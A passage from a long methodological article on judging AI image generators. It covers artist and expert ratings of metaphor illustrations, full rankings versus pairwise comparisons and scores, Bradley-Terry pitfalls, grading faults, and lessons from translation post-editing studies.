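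The paper's other figures fit either reading. In a later round, the artists marked 52% of the winning system's pictures as Perfect. If the share was similar in the first round, about 126 of the system's 300 verdicts included written changes. The average number of changes in each of those verdicts would then be 1.1 under the main text's reading and 1.7 under the alternative. The four sets of suggestions printed in the paper contain one or two changes each, so either average is possible. The calculations here follow the main text because it is explicit. Chakrabarty and colleagues released the artists' annotations, and counting the suggestions in them should show which reading is correct.

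### Pictures that people had selected

A second round with the same artists tested how much human selection improved the pictures. For each metaphor, the artists saw one picture from the collection that the experts had checked and one from the system that won the first round. Both pictures were made with DALL·E 2 and GPT-3, so the main difference was that the experts had edited descriptions and discarded poor pictures for the collection. The artists could choose either picture or call it a tie, and the team took the majority verdict.

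| Result | Unselected pictures | Selected pictures | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| Lost Cause | 5% | 1.6% | – |
| Perfect | 52% | 63.6% | – |

The 45% and 18% are shares of all cases, including ties, since the three figures add up to 100%. The paper's wording could suggest that they are shares of only the cases without a tie. Leaving out the ties, the artists preferred the selected picture about 71% of the time (45 out of 63).

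Selection helped less than that figure might suggest. In more than a third of cases, the experts' work produced no clear improvement, and the unselected pictures were already Perfect about half the time. The ties may also hide some disagreement, because three artists can split three ways, with one vote for each picture and one for a tie, and the paper gives no rule for such cases.

The Perfect and Lost Cause percentages are shares of individual verdicts, not of majority decisions. They fit whole numbers out of 300. The unselected pictures received 156 Perfect verdicts and 15 Lost Causes, and the selected pictures received 191 and 5. The unselected system's failure rate was close to its 6% in the first round, which suggests that the artists' overall standard had not changed much, though they may have rejected different pictures each time.

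Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the collection without artists. They used it to train a model that decides whether a statement follows from a picture, and the model's accuracy on 831 test pairs rose from 27.8% to 51.2%. This is evidence that the collection is useful for training, but it is little evidence about whether an illustrator would accept the pictures, because the test pictures came from the same collection.

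### The missing agreement figure

The artists' preferences in the second round had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.57, which the team describes as moderate agreement. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to three or more raters. The paper and its appendix give no agreement figure for the first round, which produced the ranking of the five systems.

The second-round figure can't fill that gap, because choosing between two pictures, with ties allowed, is too different from ranking five in strict order. Agreement varied even between more similar tasks. In a side experiment on 50 metaphors, three annotators compared pairs of pictures, again with ties allowed, but their average kappa was only 0.26. One picture in each pair came from a GPT-3 description written after intermediate steps, and the other from a description written directly. The majority preferred the version with intermediate steps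 for 27 metaphors and the direct version for 11, with 12 ties.

Without a first-round figure, readers can't tell how widely the artists shared the published preferences. The 95 Lost Causes for plain Stable Diffusion might include about 32 from each artist, or 75 from one demanding artist and 10 from each of the others. The failure rate would be 31.6% either way, but in the second case it would mostly reflect one person's standards. Differences between the artists matter less when comparing systems, because all three artists judged every system.

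### How later studies changed the method

Later researchers have borrowed the 2023 study's metaphors, prompting technique or general layout, but have tended to use different kinds of judges and ask different questions.

*The Mind's Eye* (Koushik, Nazarieh and colleagues, 2025) took its test metaphors from the 2023 collection. In the main system, a language model revised the image prompt over ten rounds using automatic scores, many of them from an AI judge, and the system kept the picture with the highest combined score. Fifteen volunteers then rated pictures for 50 metaphors on five-point scales for relevance and for how clearly each picture showed the comparison, and chose the best one overall.

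GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that produces both text and images, won 127 of these votes. The new system won 79, Google's Imagen 3 won 75, and a smaller system that the team had trained on the automatic scores won 28. But the new system had beaten GPT-4o by 0.88 to 0.82 when an AI judge rated how well the pictures conveyed the intended meaning. Part of that lead arose because the new system had used the same kind of score to help choose its pictures. Koushik and colleagues suspect that the volunteers were drawn to GPT-4o's polished style, although the team had asked them to ignore style. The team could have tested this explanation if the volunteers had also listed the changes each picture needed, as the artists did in 2023.

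Koushik and colleagues also criticise the 2023 prompting method as too literal, giving the example of a messy bedroom with a pig in it. In the first round, the artists usually ranked DALL·E 2 with a description above four other automatic systems, but none of those systems produced the subtler ideas of an illustrator, so the rankings don't show whether the criticism is right. The many Perfect verdicts are better evidence that the artists accepted a literal approach, but they don't show whether the artists would have preferred a bedroom without the pig.

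Wang and colleagues had graduate students judge pictures based on similes. Their design was much like the 2023 study's, with 100 sentences, five image generators and three raters. They labelled the pictures A to E and changed which generator each letter stood for with every sentence. The students rated each picture on five-point scales instead of ranking the set, so they could give two equally good pictures the same score. The top two generators for overall meaning scored almost the same, at 3.48 and 3.45.

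The two studies also followed opposite rules about showing the object of comparison. For "Her eyes were like peonies", the experts who built the 2023 collection wanted to see peonies in place of the eyes, while Wang and colleagues' standard would treat visible peonies as a mistake. Wang and colleagues' raters largely fit that standard, since they tended to give a picture a lower score for matching the sentence the more clearly it showed the object of comparison (correlation −0.60). In many of the similes, showing that object literally would look absurd, as with a real giraffe in a picture of tall buildings that stretch "like giraffes".

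Other teams kept the idea of working out a metaphor's meaning before generating a picture. In *CMIG*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that identifies the two things being compared, chooses which properties to carry over and then decides how to show them. They report that this gave a better balance of metaphor quality, visual coherence and controllability in human ratings.

The system in *Beyond Pixels* (2026) takes the creative idea from an existing picture and applies it to a new subject. For instance, it turned one picture's idea into an advertisement for "American Fries" in which the fries form New York landmarks. The team adapted the 2023 prompting method for comparison, and three AI judges each scored the results on three ten-point scales. The 2023 method beat four plain image generators on all nine scores, but the new system beat it on all nine. The prompting method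 therefore seems to have stayed useful for longer than the image generators of 2023, at least according to AI judges.

The human study in *Beyond Pixels* left out the 2023 method, so people did not check that result. The study had 100 participants aged 14 to 55, with no stated requirement for art training. Each participant rated 225 pictures on five scales, for a total of 1,125 ratings, and then compared pictures in pairs. They preferred the new system to GPT-Image in 64% of pairs and to Google's Banana-pro in 67%. The workload was heavy enough to encourage quick answers, and the ratings don't show what an illustrator would need to fix.

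The largest of these evaluations relies mainly on an AI judge. For *Blending Concepts*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,500 visual metaphors from Pinterest and wrote prompts for 11 image generators to recreate each idea. For every generated picture, the AI judge answered multiple-choice questions about whether both things in the metaphor were recognisable, how the picture combined them, what it meant and which parts of the two things corresponded. It also rated, from 1 to 5, how clearly, logically and harmoniously the picture expressed the metaphor.

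The results show that image generators have improved a lot since 2023. The best one, GPT Image 1.5, scored 94% on the questions about whether both things were recognisable and 98% on meaning. It scored lower on how the picture combined the two things (78%) and on how well their parts matched (77%). Several weaker generators also lost the visual idea of a metaphor while including everything in it. For example, when the metaphor was a cigarette whose shadow is shaped like a handgun, they merged the cigarette and the gun into one object.

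Chen and colleagues also retested whether a fuller description helps. One set of prompts named the two things and the intended meaning, while another described the finished picture in detail. The detailed prompts raised the overall score on the multiple-choice questions by 11 percentage points for FLUX.2-dev, a freely downloadable generator, but by only 3 for GPT Image 1.5. Some improvement was expected because the team had used the detailed descriptions to write the questions. The ratings from 1 to 5 mostly avoid that problem and show a similar pattern. FLUX.2-dev rose from 3.62 to 4.09, while GPT Image 1.5 slipped from 4.30 to 4.24. The strongest generators thus seem to need much less of the help that GPT-3 gave DALL·E 2. The comparison isn't exact, because even the shorter prompts explained the metaphor, while the plain systems of 2023 received only the sentence itself.

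To check the AI judge, five people trained in the theory of visual metaphor answered the same questions about 200 pictures. The judge was about 80% accurate overall against their answers, after adjusting for some answers being more common than others. Its accuracy was lowest, at 71%, on how a picture combined its two subjects, which was also one of the areas where the generators did worst. All 200 pictures came from FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image, two generators from the middle of the ranking, so the check didn't cover GPT Image 1.5 or its closest rival, Nano Banana 2, whose overall scores on the questions were 0.6 points apart.

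## Choosing between full rankings, pairs and rating scales

When an artist ranks five pictures for one prompt, the ranking shows which picture the artist prefers in each of the ten possible pairs. A researcher could instead show the pictures two at a time, or show each one alone and ask for a score. The format can change the result. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) found that the order of image generators depended on the rating format and the set of prompts, though some sets of prompts gave much the same order in every format.

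### What each format asks of the rater

A full ranking is quick when the rater can see everything at once. Five illustrations fit on one screen, but someone ranking five videos has to remember the first while watching the last. A ranking without ties also makes the rater put one picture above another even when the two seem equally poor.

Choosing between two pictures is easier, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of systems. With n systems, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs per prompt. The table shows the work for 100 prompts at 24 seconds per comparison, the average time available to the designers Zhu and colleagues hired.

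| Systems | Scores per prompt | Pairs per prompt | Hours for one rater to compare every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 30 |
| 13 | 13 | 78 | 52 |

For *TIT-Score* (2025), 15 trained annotators compared images from 13 generators in pairs, and the team used the results to work out a full ranking for each prompt.

Researchers can skip some pairs by assuming that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Sorting five pictures this way takes at most seven comparisons instead of ten. But one careless answer can then put a picture several places too high, and the skipped comparisons might have exposed the mistake.

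Scores need only one judgement per picture, and researchers can add a new system later without showing raters the old ones again. Otani and colleagues chose scores for their crowd study partly because a system can win a comparison just by being paired with a weak one, and the systems used for comparison soon go out of date. They accept that scores are harder to give than comparisons and tend to be noisier.

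Scores can also miss small differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a study of chatbot answers, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Comparisons pick up such differences, but they don't show whether any of the pictures is good, since one of five posters will rank first even if all five have misspelt headlines.

### When the average rank misleads

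Suppose artists rank three image generators on many prompts. In 60% of the rankings the order is A, B, C, and in the other 40% it is B, C, A. The average ranks, where 1 is best, are:

- A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8
- B: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6
- C: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6

B has the best average rank, although the artists prefer A to B 60% of the time. If the researcher removes C and changes nothing else, A's average rank improves to 1.4 while B's stays at 1.6, so A leads.

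A system's average rank is 1 plus the average number of rivals placed above it, so that average depends on which rivals the researcher included. C adds 0.4 to A's average rank and nothing to B's, because it ranks above A 40% of the time and never above B.

B's lead reflects the fact that it never comes last, while A comes last 40% of the time. An art director might find B safer if last place meant an unusable picture, but the ranks don't show whether it did. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) points out that averaging ranks treats all differences in rank as equally important. The gap between first and second place counts the same whether the two pictures are nearly identical or one of them is terrible.

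Suppose C is a weaker version of B from the same company. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) describes this situation in tests of machine-learning algorithms, where a team enters its new algorithm and some weaker variants against an established rival. When the new algorithm wins, its variants may also beat the rival and push it down several places, but when the rival wins, the new algorithm still comes second. If B's company entered three weaker versions instead of one, and all finished just behind B, A's average rank would worsen to 2.6 while B's stayed at 1.6, even though the artists would still prefer A to B 60% of the time.

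The same thing can happen without any attempt to rig the result. Benavoli and colleagues compared the same two real algorithms in ten groups, each with two other algorithms. A common test based on average ranks found a significant difference between the original two in seven groups but not in the other three. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023), replacing one algorithm in the group made two others swap places. The average ranks in the 2023 metaphor study also depend on its mix of three Stable Diffusion systems and two DALL·E 2 systems.

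Researchers with full rankings can deal with this by also reporting how often each system beat each of the others. Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing whether A is better than B using only the results for A and B. The simplest such test is the sign test, which counts the prompts on which each system did better and gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if the two were equally good.

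### The Bradley-Terry model

Public rankings of image generators, often called arenas, collect people's choices between two anonymous outputs. Arenas commonly use the Bradley-Terry model to rank the generators from these choices, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field. Alibaba AI Arena requires at least 10,000 comparisons per system before it reports a result. Hopkins and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model with much smaller panels of professionals.

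The model gives each system a strength. The probability that A beats B is then:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A beats B 67% of the time (4/6), B beats C 67% of the time (2/3), and A beats C 80% of the time (4/5). Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities. In practice the researcher starts with the judges' choices, and a computer finds the strengths that fit them best. Arenas often convert the strengths to Elo points, a scale from chess on which doubling the strength adds about 120 points.

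This is useful when raters haven't compared every pair. If they have compared A with B and B with C, the model can estimate how A would do against C. But it assumes that quality runs along a single scale, so that each system has the same strength whatever it is compared with and whoever is judging. It therefore can't represent a cycle in which raters usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The three generators in the average-rank example don't fit this assumption. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting strengths are about 1 for A, 1.36 for B and 0.29 for C.

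| Pair | Actual share of wins for the first system | Bradley-Terry estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model puts B first, as the average rank did, and estimates that A loses to B more often than it wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when judges differ in ways the model doesn't account for, and all pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry orders the systems by their average chance of winning. With complete rankings, that is the same order as the average rank.

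Pairs that appear more often have more influence on the result. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when the data don't fit the model, the result is the model's closest fit to the data, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. A researcher who collected many extra comparisons of A and B could therefore move A into first place without any artist changing their mind. A table like the one above makes such problems easy to spot.

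### The same experts, scoring and comparing

Most studies use a single format, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the judges. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment in which the same experts used two formats. Fifteen specialists from fine-arts academies judged 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of flower-and-bird, landscape and figure paintings. Each specialist judged one type, so every painting had five judges.

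The experts first scored each painting from 1 to 5 for brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared paintings of the same type in pairs on the same five qualities, with ties allowed. Fifty paintings make 1,225 possible pairs, and the team used 612 of them.

The comparisons produced more similar rankings than the scores did. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings and runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. The experts used the scale very differently from one another, even though they could look at reference paintings for each level at any time. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s they gave ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may come from the different types of painting.

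Kendall's W probably exaggerates the advantage of comparing. Each painting appeared in about 24 pairs per expert but received only one score from that expert for each quality, so random errors had more chance to cancel out in the comparisons. The team also used the scores to work out which painting each expert would have chosen in the same 612 pairs. Agreement on individual pairs (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.31 for these inferred choices and 0.37 for the actual comparisons. Even this difference may partly reflect practice, because the experts had already studied the paintings once before comparing them.

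The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, and the scores took about 7. In the time spent on comparisons, the team could have collected about 15 times as many scores, from more experts or for more paintings. Comparing two paintings was not much quicker than scoring one. The experts' median times ranged from 21 to 28 seconds per pair and from 12 to 46 seconds per painting.

In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) found that a comparison took 10.7 seconds and a direct rating 27.3. But the correlation between raters was about 30% lower when comparing than when rating directly. The test had five raters making only ten comparisons each, so it is much weaker evidence than the painting study, but it is still a reason not to assume that comparisons always improve agreement.

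Zhao, Lin and colleagues combined the two formats by using the scores of a few paintings to set the scale and the comparisons to place the rest on it. As "anchors" for the scale, they chose paintings on which the experts' scores nearly agreed, usually two each at levels 2, 3 and 4. They calculated the final scores in two ways, one based on Elo and the other on a version of Bradley-Terry that allows for ties, and the results differed by an average of 0.16 points. Without anchors the difference was 0.28, although the two methods still put the paintings in almost the same order.

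Researchers could also use anchors to compare image generators. Before the main ratings, the artists could agree on a picture for each prompt that is just good enough to deliver to a client. Researchers would then include it, unidentified, in the comparisons. A generator that usually beats this picture is acceptable by the artists' own standard, and the same comparisons would show how it ranks against its rivals.

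### Different winners at different stages of work

One overall ranking also hides how professionals' preferences change as a job progresses. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins and colleagues divided creative work into ideation (searching for a promising direction), mockup (developing the chosen direction) and refinement (making small corrections to nearly finished work). For each prompt, professionals compared four AI models in all six pairs and had to choose a winner in each. The table shows how often each model won in three of the five fields.

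| Field and model | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad images: GPT Image 1.5 | 58% | 66% | 58% |
| Ad images: Gemini 3 Pro Image | 51% | 63% | 39% |
| Ad images: Seedream 4.5 | 46% | 35% | 58% |
| Ad images: Flux 2 Pro | 45% | 36% | 46% |
| Brand images: GPT Image 1.5 | 63% | 53% | 57% |
| Brand images: Gemini 3 Pro Image | 49% | 63% | 66% |
| Brand images: Seedream 4.5 | 38% | 42% | 48% |
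| Brand images: Flux 2 Max | 50% | 41% | 29% |
| Product videos: Veo 3.1 | 61% | 56% | 39% |
| Product videos: Kling 3.0 Pro | 51% | 61% | 52% |
| Product videos: Grok Imagine | 46% | 44% | 56% |
| Product videos: Seedance 1.5 Pro | 42% | 39% | 53% |

In product videos, Veo fell from first place in ideation to last in refinement. The professionals' comments suggest this was because it added new elements when the prompt asked for a specific correction. Its average score for following the prompt fell from 3.81 out of 5 to 2.78. In ad images, typography rose from 3% of the points professionals raised in ideation to about 34% in refinement, where Seedream did much better than before.

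Smaller changes in the table could easily be due to chance. Each field had only about six prompts per phase, and each model produced one output per prompt. For ad images, each percentage comes from about 90 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least ten points. The prompts also changed from phase to phase, so some models might have ranked differently with another six ideation prompts.

Which model leads sometimes depends on whether the researcher counts comparisons won or first places. Besides the percentages above, the paper has a table of "win rates" that add up to 100% for the four models in each phase. These are apparently shares of first places, since shares of comparisons won would add up to 200%. By that measure, Gemini led brand ideation with 38% to GPT Image's 33%, even though GPT Image won far more of its comparisons. Together, the two sets of figures imply that when Gemini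 didn't come first, its average place was about 3.5 out of 4.

This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that no model led all three phases in any field. Gemini led all three phases for brand images if first places are counted. GPT Image led two phases for ad images and tied for the lead in the third if comparisons are counted instead. The conclusion is too sweeping, though the evidence that different phases favour different models is still fairly good, especially for video.

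Hopkins and colleagues also collected scores, which help show how good the winners were. When refining landing pages, GPT 5.3 Codex won only 40% of its comparisons, the lowest share of the four models, yet its pages averaged 4.07 out of 5 for usability. Grok Imagine won the most comparisons in video refinement, but its videos averaged only 3.39. Different people judged the two fields, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, someone choosing tools would want to know that the losing web pages were probably usable, while the winning videos were less certain to be.

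### Ties, positions and the number of systems

If raters must always choose a winner, they can't avoid hard decisions, but they have to guess when they see no difference. Allowing ties removes the need to guess, but raters differ in how readily they call them. In the painting study, one expert never called a tie, while another did so in 25.7% of comparisons.

Rating methods usually treat a tie as a sign that two systems are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on three sets of arena votes about chatbots and models that interpret images, where 30–40% of the votes were ties. Ties were more common when the question was very easy or had an objective answer, and how close the two systems' ratings were made little difference. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating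 method.

Two generators may tie on an easy prompt because both do well, or on a hard one because both fail. Offering judges "both good" and "both poor" as separate answers distinguishes these cases. The researcher can then report how often judges chose each answer and check whether leaving out ties changes the generators' ranking.

Position on the screen also has a small effect. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers picking the images most like a reference image favoured the first one in the row, particularly when the choices were very similar. For chatbot answers, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a 5.1% difference in preference, possibly because the later answer made a stronger impression. Randomising positions keeps the effect from favouring one system, and repeating a few pairs with the sides swapped shows how much position affects each rater.

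For up to about five still images, a full ranking is usually the way to get every comparison with the least work. With more systems, or with videos, pairs are more manageable, and raters don't need to judge every pair. Zhao, Lin and colleagues tested this with choices made by an AI model and found that half the pairs gave almost the same order as the full set (correlation 0.986). The pairs have to link all the systems, though. If raters compare six generators only within two separate groups of three, no calculation can show which group is better.

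The researcher should choose the systems before seeing any results, and include several versions of one generator only if the study is about those versions. A small pilot can remove systems that are clearly too weak to matter. Cutting from ten systems to six reduces the number of pairs per prompt from 45 to 15, which gives the artists three times as long to look at each pair.

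## Recording failures and the changes an image needs

A ranking doesn't show whether any of the images is usable, so a researcher can also ask raters to reject bad images, grade their faults, mark the faulty regions or list the changes each image needs. Each method gives a number for comparing systems, but the number means little unless the raters agree on what counts as a fault.

### Rejecting an image

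The simplest record is a yes-or-no verdict, which gives a failure rate. Before the ratings start, the researcher has to tell raters what the picture is for and how much repair they may assume. An illustrator might reject a bedroom with a three-legged chair as a printed page but accept it as a rough sketch to show the author. The verdict also depends on who will do the repairs, because a retoucher can paint in a chair leg quickly, while someone who can only write another prompt may never get it right.

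One workable rule is to reject a picture if starting again would take less time than repairing it. Artists make that decision in their own work, so they probably find it easier than deciding whether a picture is "bad". The form could also have a box for the main reason for rejection, which would add almost no extra work. Without it, two generators that both fail 20% of the time would look the same, even if one misspells headlines and the other ignores half the prompt.

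### Grades of severity

Zhu and colleagues' designers also graded each image's hallucinations as None, Minor or Major when they judged overall preference. Each group of five designers produced 1,600 labels, of which about 55% were None, 35% Minor and 10% Major. Alpha was only 0.141 in the style group and 0.165 in the layout group, slightly lower than for the rankings.

The definitions may be part of the problem, because they grade an element by how far it strays from the prompt rather than by how much harm it does. A misspelled bakery name on a generated logo would be Minor because it is related to the prompt, even though the bakery couldn't use the logo. A stray leaf in the corner would be Major because it is unrelated to the prompt, though the bakery might not mind it.

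The five designers split only between None and Minor about as often as they would by chance. They did so on 57% of images in the style group and 52% in the layout group, which is why Zhu and colleagues describe the disagreement as concentrated between those two labels. Five people labelling at random, with 55% None, 35% Minor and 10% Major, would do so on about 53% of images. There is a little more evidence of a shared standard in the images where the designers split only between Minor and Major, since all five agreed that something was wrong. These were 5% of images, compared with about 1% for random labels.

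Translators usually grade errors by their effect. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework. An error was major if it could mislead the reader or appeared in an important place, and minor if it was noticeable but would not mislead anyone. A third grade, neutral, recorded the reviewer's own preferences and did not affect the score. W3C's *MQM Terminology* likewise defines severity by an error's effect on the usability of the text.

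To combine the grades into one score, the researcher has to decide how many minor faults equal a major one. The weights in *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, differ from those of Freitag and colleagues, who departed from the weights that the MQM standard recommends.

| Scheme | Minor | Major | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, rescaled so that minor = 1 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
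| Freitag and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| MQM standard | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose one picture has four minor faults and another has one major fault. The first is worse under the Parliament's weights (4 points against 3) and better under the other two. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. A study of images would need to test the weights for itself. If the order of the generators changes when the weight for a major fault goes from 3 to 10, the researcher should report each grade of fault separately.

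### Strict and lenient raters

Every designer in a group in Zhu and colleagues' study labelled images from all four generators, so differences in strictness between designers could not be mistaken for differences between generators. The most lenient designer labelled 3% of images Major, and the strictest labelled 26%. If the first had judged only generator A and the second only generator B, B would have appeared to fail nearly nine times as often, even if the generators were equally good. If both had judged both generators, each generator would have averaged 14.5%.

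Better definitions reduce differences in strictness but don't remove them. Six professionals marked errors in Chinese-to-English translations for Freitag and colleagues. They were trained in MQM, used the same written definitions of the grades, and each marked a similar share of every system's translations. The strictest still averaged 6.27 error points per segment (usually a sentence), and the most lenient averaged 3.50.

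In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) measured how much the way work is assigned to raters affects whether results replicate. They simulated repeated studies by drawing thousands of ratings by professional translators from a larger set, then calculated how often a second study would put systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. For English-to-German translation, this probability roughly doubled when one rater judged all the systems' versions of a document, compared with assigning versions without that restriction.

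Giving each rater an equal number of outputs from every system, but for different documents, helped less. With pictures, an artist who judges hands severely might get portraits from one generator and landscapes from another, and would then judge the first generator more harshly despite seeing equal numbers from both. Each rater needs to see every system's image for the same prompt.

A researcher who can't afford to have three artists judge every prompt could divide the prompts among them, provided that each artist judges the full set of pictures for each prompt they're given. With a fixed budget, Riley and colleagues got more stable rankings by rating many documents once than by rating half as many twice. They warn that other kinds of work may differ, and artists' tastes probably vary more than translators' views of an error.

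Even then, a strict rater has more influence than a lenient one on the size of the difference between systems. Suppose generator B fails half as often as A. The strict designer rejects 26% of A's images and 13% of B's, and the lenient one rejects 3% and 1.5%. The average gap is 7.25 points, and about 90% of it comes from the strict designer. Riley and colleagues weakly recommend correcting for this by subtracting each rater's mean from their scores and dividing by the spread of those scores. With only a few artists, it is clearer to print each one's failure rates so readers can see whether they all favour the same generator.

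### Marking the faulty regions

Raters can avoid words like "minor" by painting over whatever looks wrong. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) compared this method with an ordinary five-point scale. They chose 30 prompts that commonly cause visible defects, including some for people, animals and vehicles, and ran each through three generators. The same six annotators used both methods. All had postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, so they probably knew how generators fail, but the team did not recruit them as artists.

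Alpha was 0.39 with the five-point scale and 0.82 with the brush, which scored each picture by the share of its pixels that the annotator painted over. The share of images with "extreme disagreement", meaning that their highest and lowest scores were at least 40% of the scale apart, fell from 62.2% with the five-point scale to 0% with the brush.

The fall in extreme disagreement is much less impressive than it looks, because the two scales affect how often large gaps occur, however well people agree. On the five-point scale, a gap of two points counted as extreme, and six people can easily produce one. If all six chose 2, 3 or 4 at random, 83% of images would count as extreme disagreements, even though every rating would be within one point of the middle.

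With the brush, the areas two annotators painted would have to differ in size by at least 40% of the whole picture. Few faults are that big. In a later evaluation of four generators, two of which were also in this test, average artifact scores ran from 0.995 to 0.998 out of 1, which implies that annotators painted over about 0.2% to 0.5% of the average picture. If one annotator paints over a deformed hand and another paints over a chair leg, their scores might be 0.99 and 0.98, which is close agreement by this measure even though they marked none of the same pixels. The change of scale could therefore explain the entire fall to 0%.

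The rise in alpha is better evidence. Alpha compares disagreement with the spread of the scores, so it doesn't rise automatically when all the scores fall in a narrower range. But here it measures agreement on how much of the picture is faulty, not on where the faults are. A few badly damaged pictures could also account for much of that agreement, which would fit the wide confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.89. Measuring how much the annotators' painted areas overlap would test agreement more directly.

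Annotators need separate rules for brush marks. Some marked reflections and compression flaws while others didn't, and they differed in how far they painted around a defect. Eldesokey and colleagues kept the instructions short to imitate ordinary crowd work, and acknowledge that the method does not fully capture missing objects or parts. A rater can't easily mark a missing chair leg, for example. The size of the marked area is also a poor guide to how serious a defect is, since a sixth finger covers very little of a portrait while a slightly blurred sky may cover half of it.

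Marking worked well for lettering, which divides naturally into parts. Annotators judged each requested word as right or wrong and marked any gap where extra text had appeared. Alpha was 0.89 with this method, 0.81 with a rating scale and 0.63 with a single yes-or-no question, though the confidence intervals for the first two overlap. Extreme disagreement was 3.9% with word-by-word marking and 28.75% with the yes-or-no question, but that comparison is uneven because any disagreement on a yes-or-no question counts as extreme.

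### Counting corrections in translation

Researchers in machine translation were counting corrections long before image generators existed. They had a similar difficulty, because a sentence has many acceptable translations. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, describe a measure that compares a machine's sentence with one by a human translator:

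edit rate = number of edits / average number of words in the human translations

An edit adds, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a phrase. Moving a phrase counts as one edit, regardless of its length or how far it moves. In one example, the machine wrote "the Saudis" instead of "Saudi Arabia" (two edits), put "this week" earlier in the sentence and left out "American". That made four edits for 13 words, or 31%, although only the missing "American" affected the meaning.

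Snover and colleagues therefore had people correct the machine's own sentence until it was fluent and had the right meaning, then counted the edits between the two versions. On 100 sentences from each of two systems, the average edit rate fell from 49.6% to 33.5%, because the first figure had included many differences that were not mistakes.

The editors needed coaching to make as few changes as possible. Without it, they had no reason to keep the machine's wording, so the edit rate was much higher. Later work suggests how large this effect can be. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, gave two groups the same instructions for correcting 24 French translations of scientific abstracts. Translators and linguists lengthened the text by about 1%, while language-technology researchers, who were encouraged to work on abstracts of their own papers, lengthened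 it by about 12%. Some of the extra words may have corrected real omissions, but authors also like to improve their own work.

*Confident but Wrong* (2026) reports that 49.5% of editors' corrections to literary translations were purely stylistic. An AI model sorted the corrections, and three native speakers of Sinhala checked a sample of its labels. If illustrators behave like these editors, about half the changes they suggest for an image could be preferences rather than repairs.

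A low edit count can also be misleading. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier comparison in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little. The researchers who made the comparison suggested that non-experts miss subtle faults and tend to accept a sentence that is hard to fix. An edit count therefore partly measures the rater's ability to see a better version.

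The count also doesn't show how hard the work was. *Time Is Effort* (2025) divides the effort of correcting a text into technical, cognitive and temporal parts, and edit distance measures only the technical part. Editing time is an alternative measure, but *QE4PE* (2025) found that speed depended more on the individual translator than on whether the software highlighted likely errors. Times are therefore more useful for comparing one artist's work on several systems than for comparing artists.

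### Professional and crowd rankings of translations

Freitag and colleagues also tested whether professionals and crowd workers rank systems differently. They took ten translations of the same Chinese news texts, two by people and eight by machines. Crowd workers and one group of professionals each rated every segment from 0 to 6, and a separate group of professionals listed the errors. The table shows five of the ten, with ranks in brackets. A lower error score is better.

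| Translation | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 5.85 (10) |

The crowd ranked one machine translator above both human translators, while the professionals ranked both humans first. Changing the judges affected the ranking far more than changing the form did. Two groups of professionals produced nearly the same order, one using a simple scale and the other a list of errors. The comparison is not perfectly even, because each segment had three professional ratings and only one from the crowd. The crowd's average scores for nine of the ten translations were between 4.91 and 5.11, so the workers saw little difference in quality among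 most of them.

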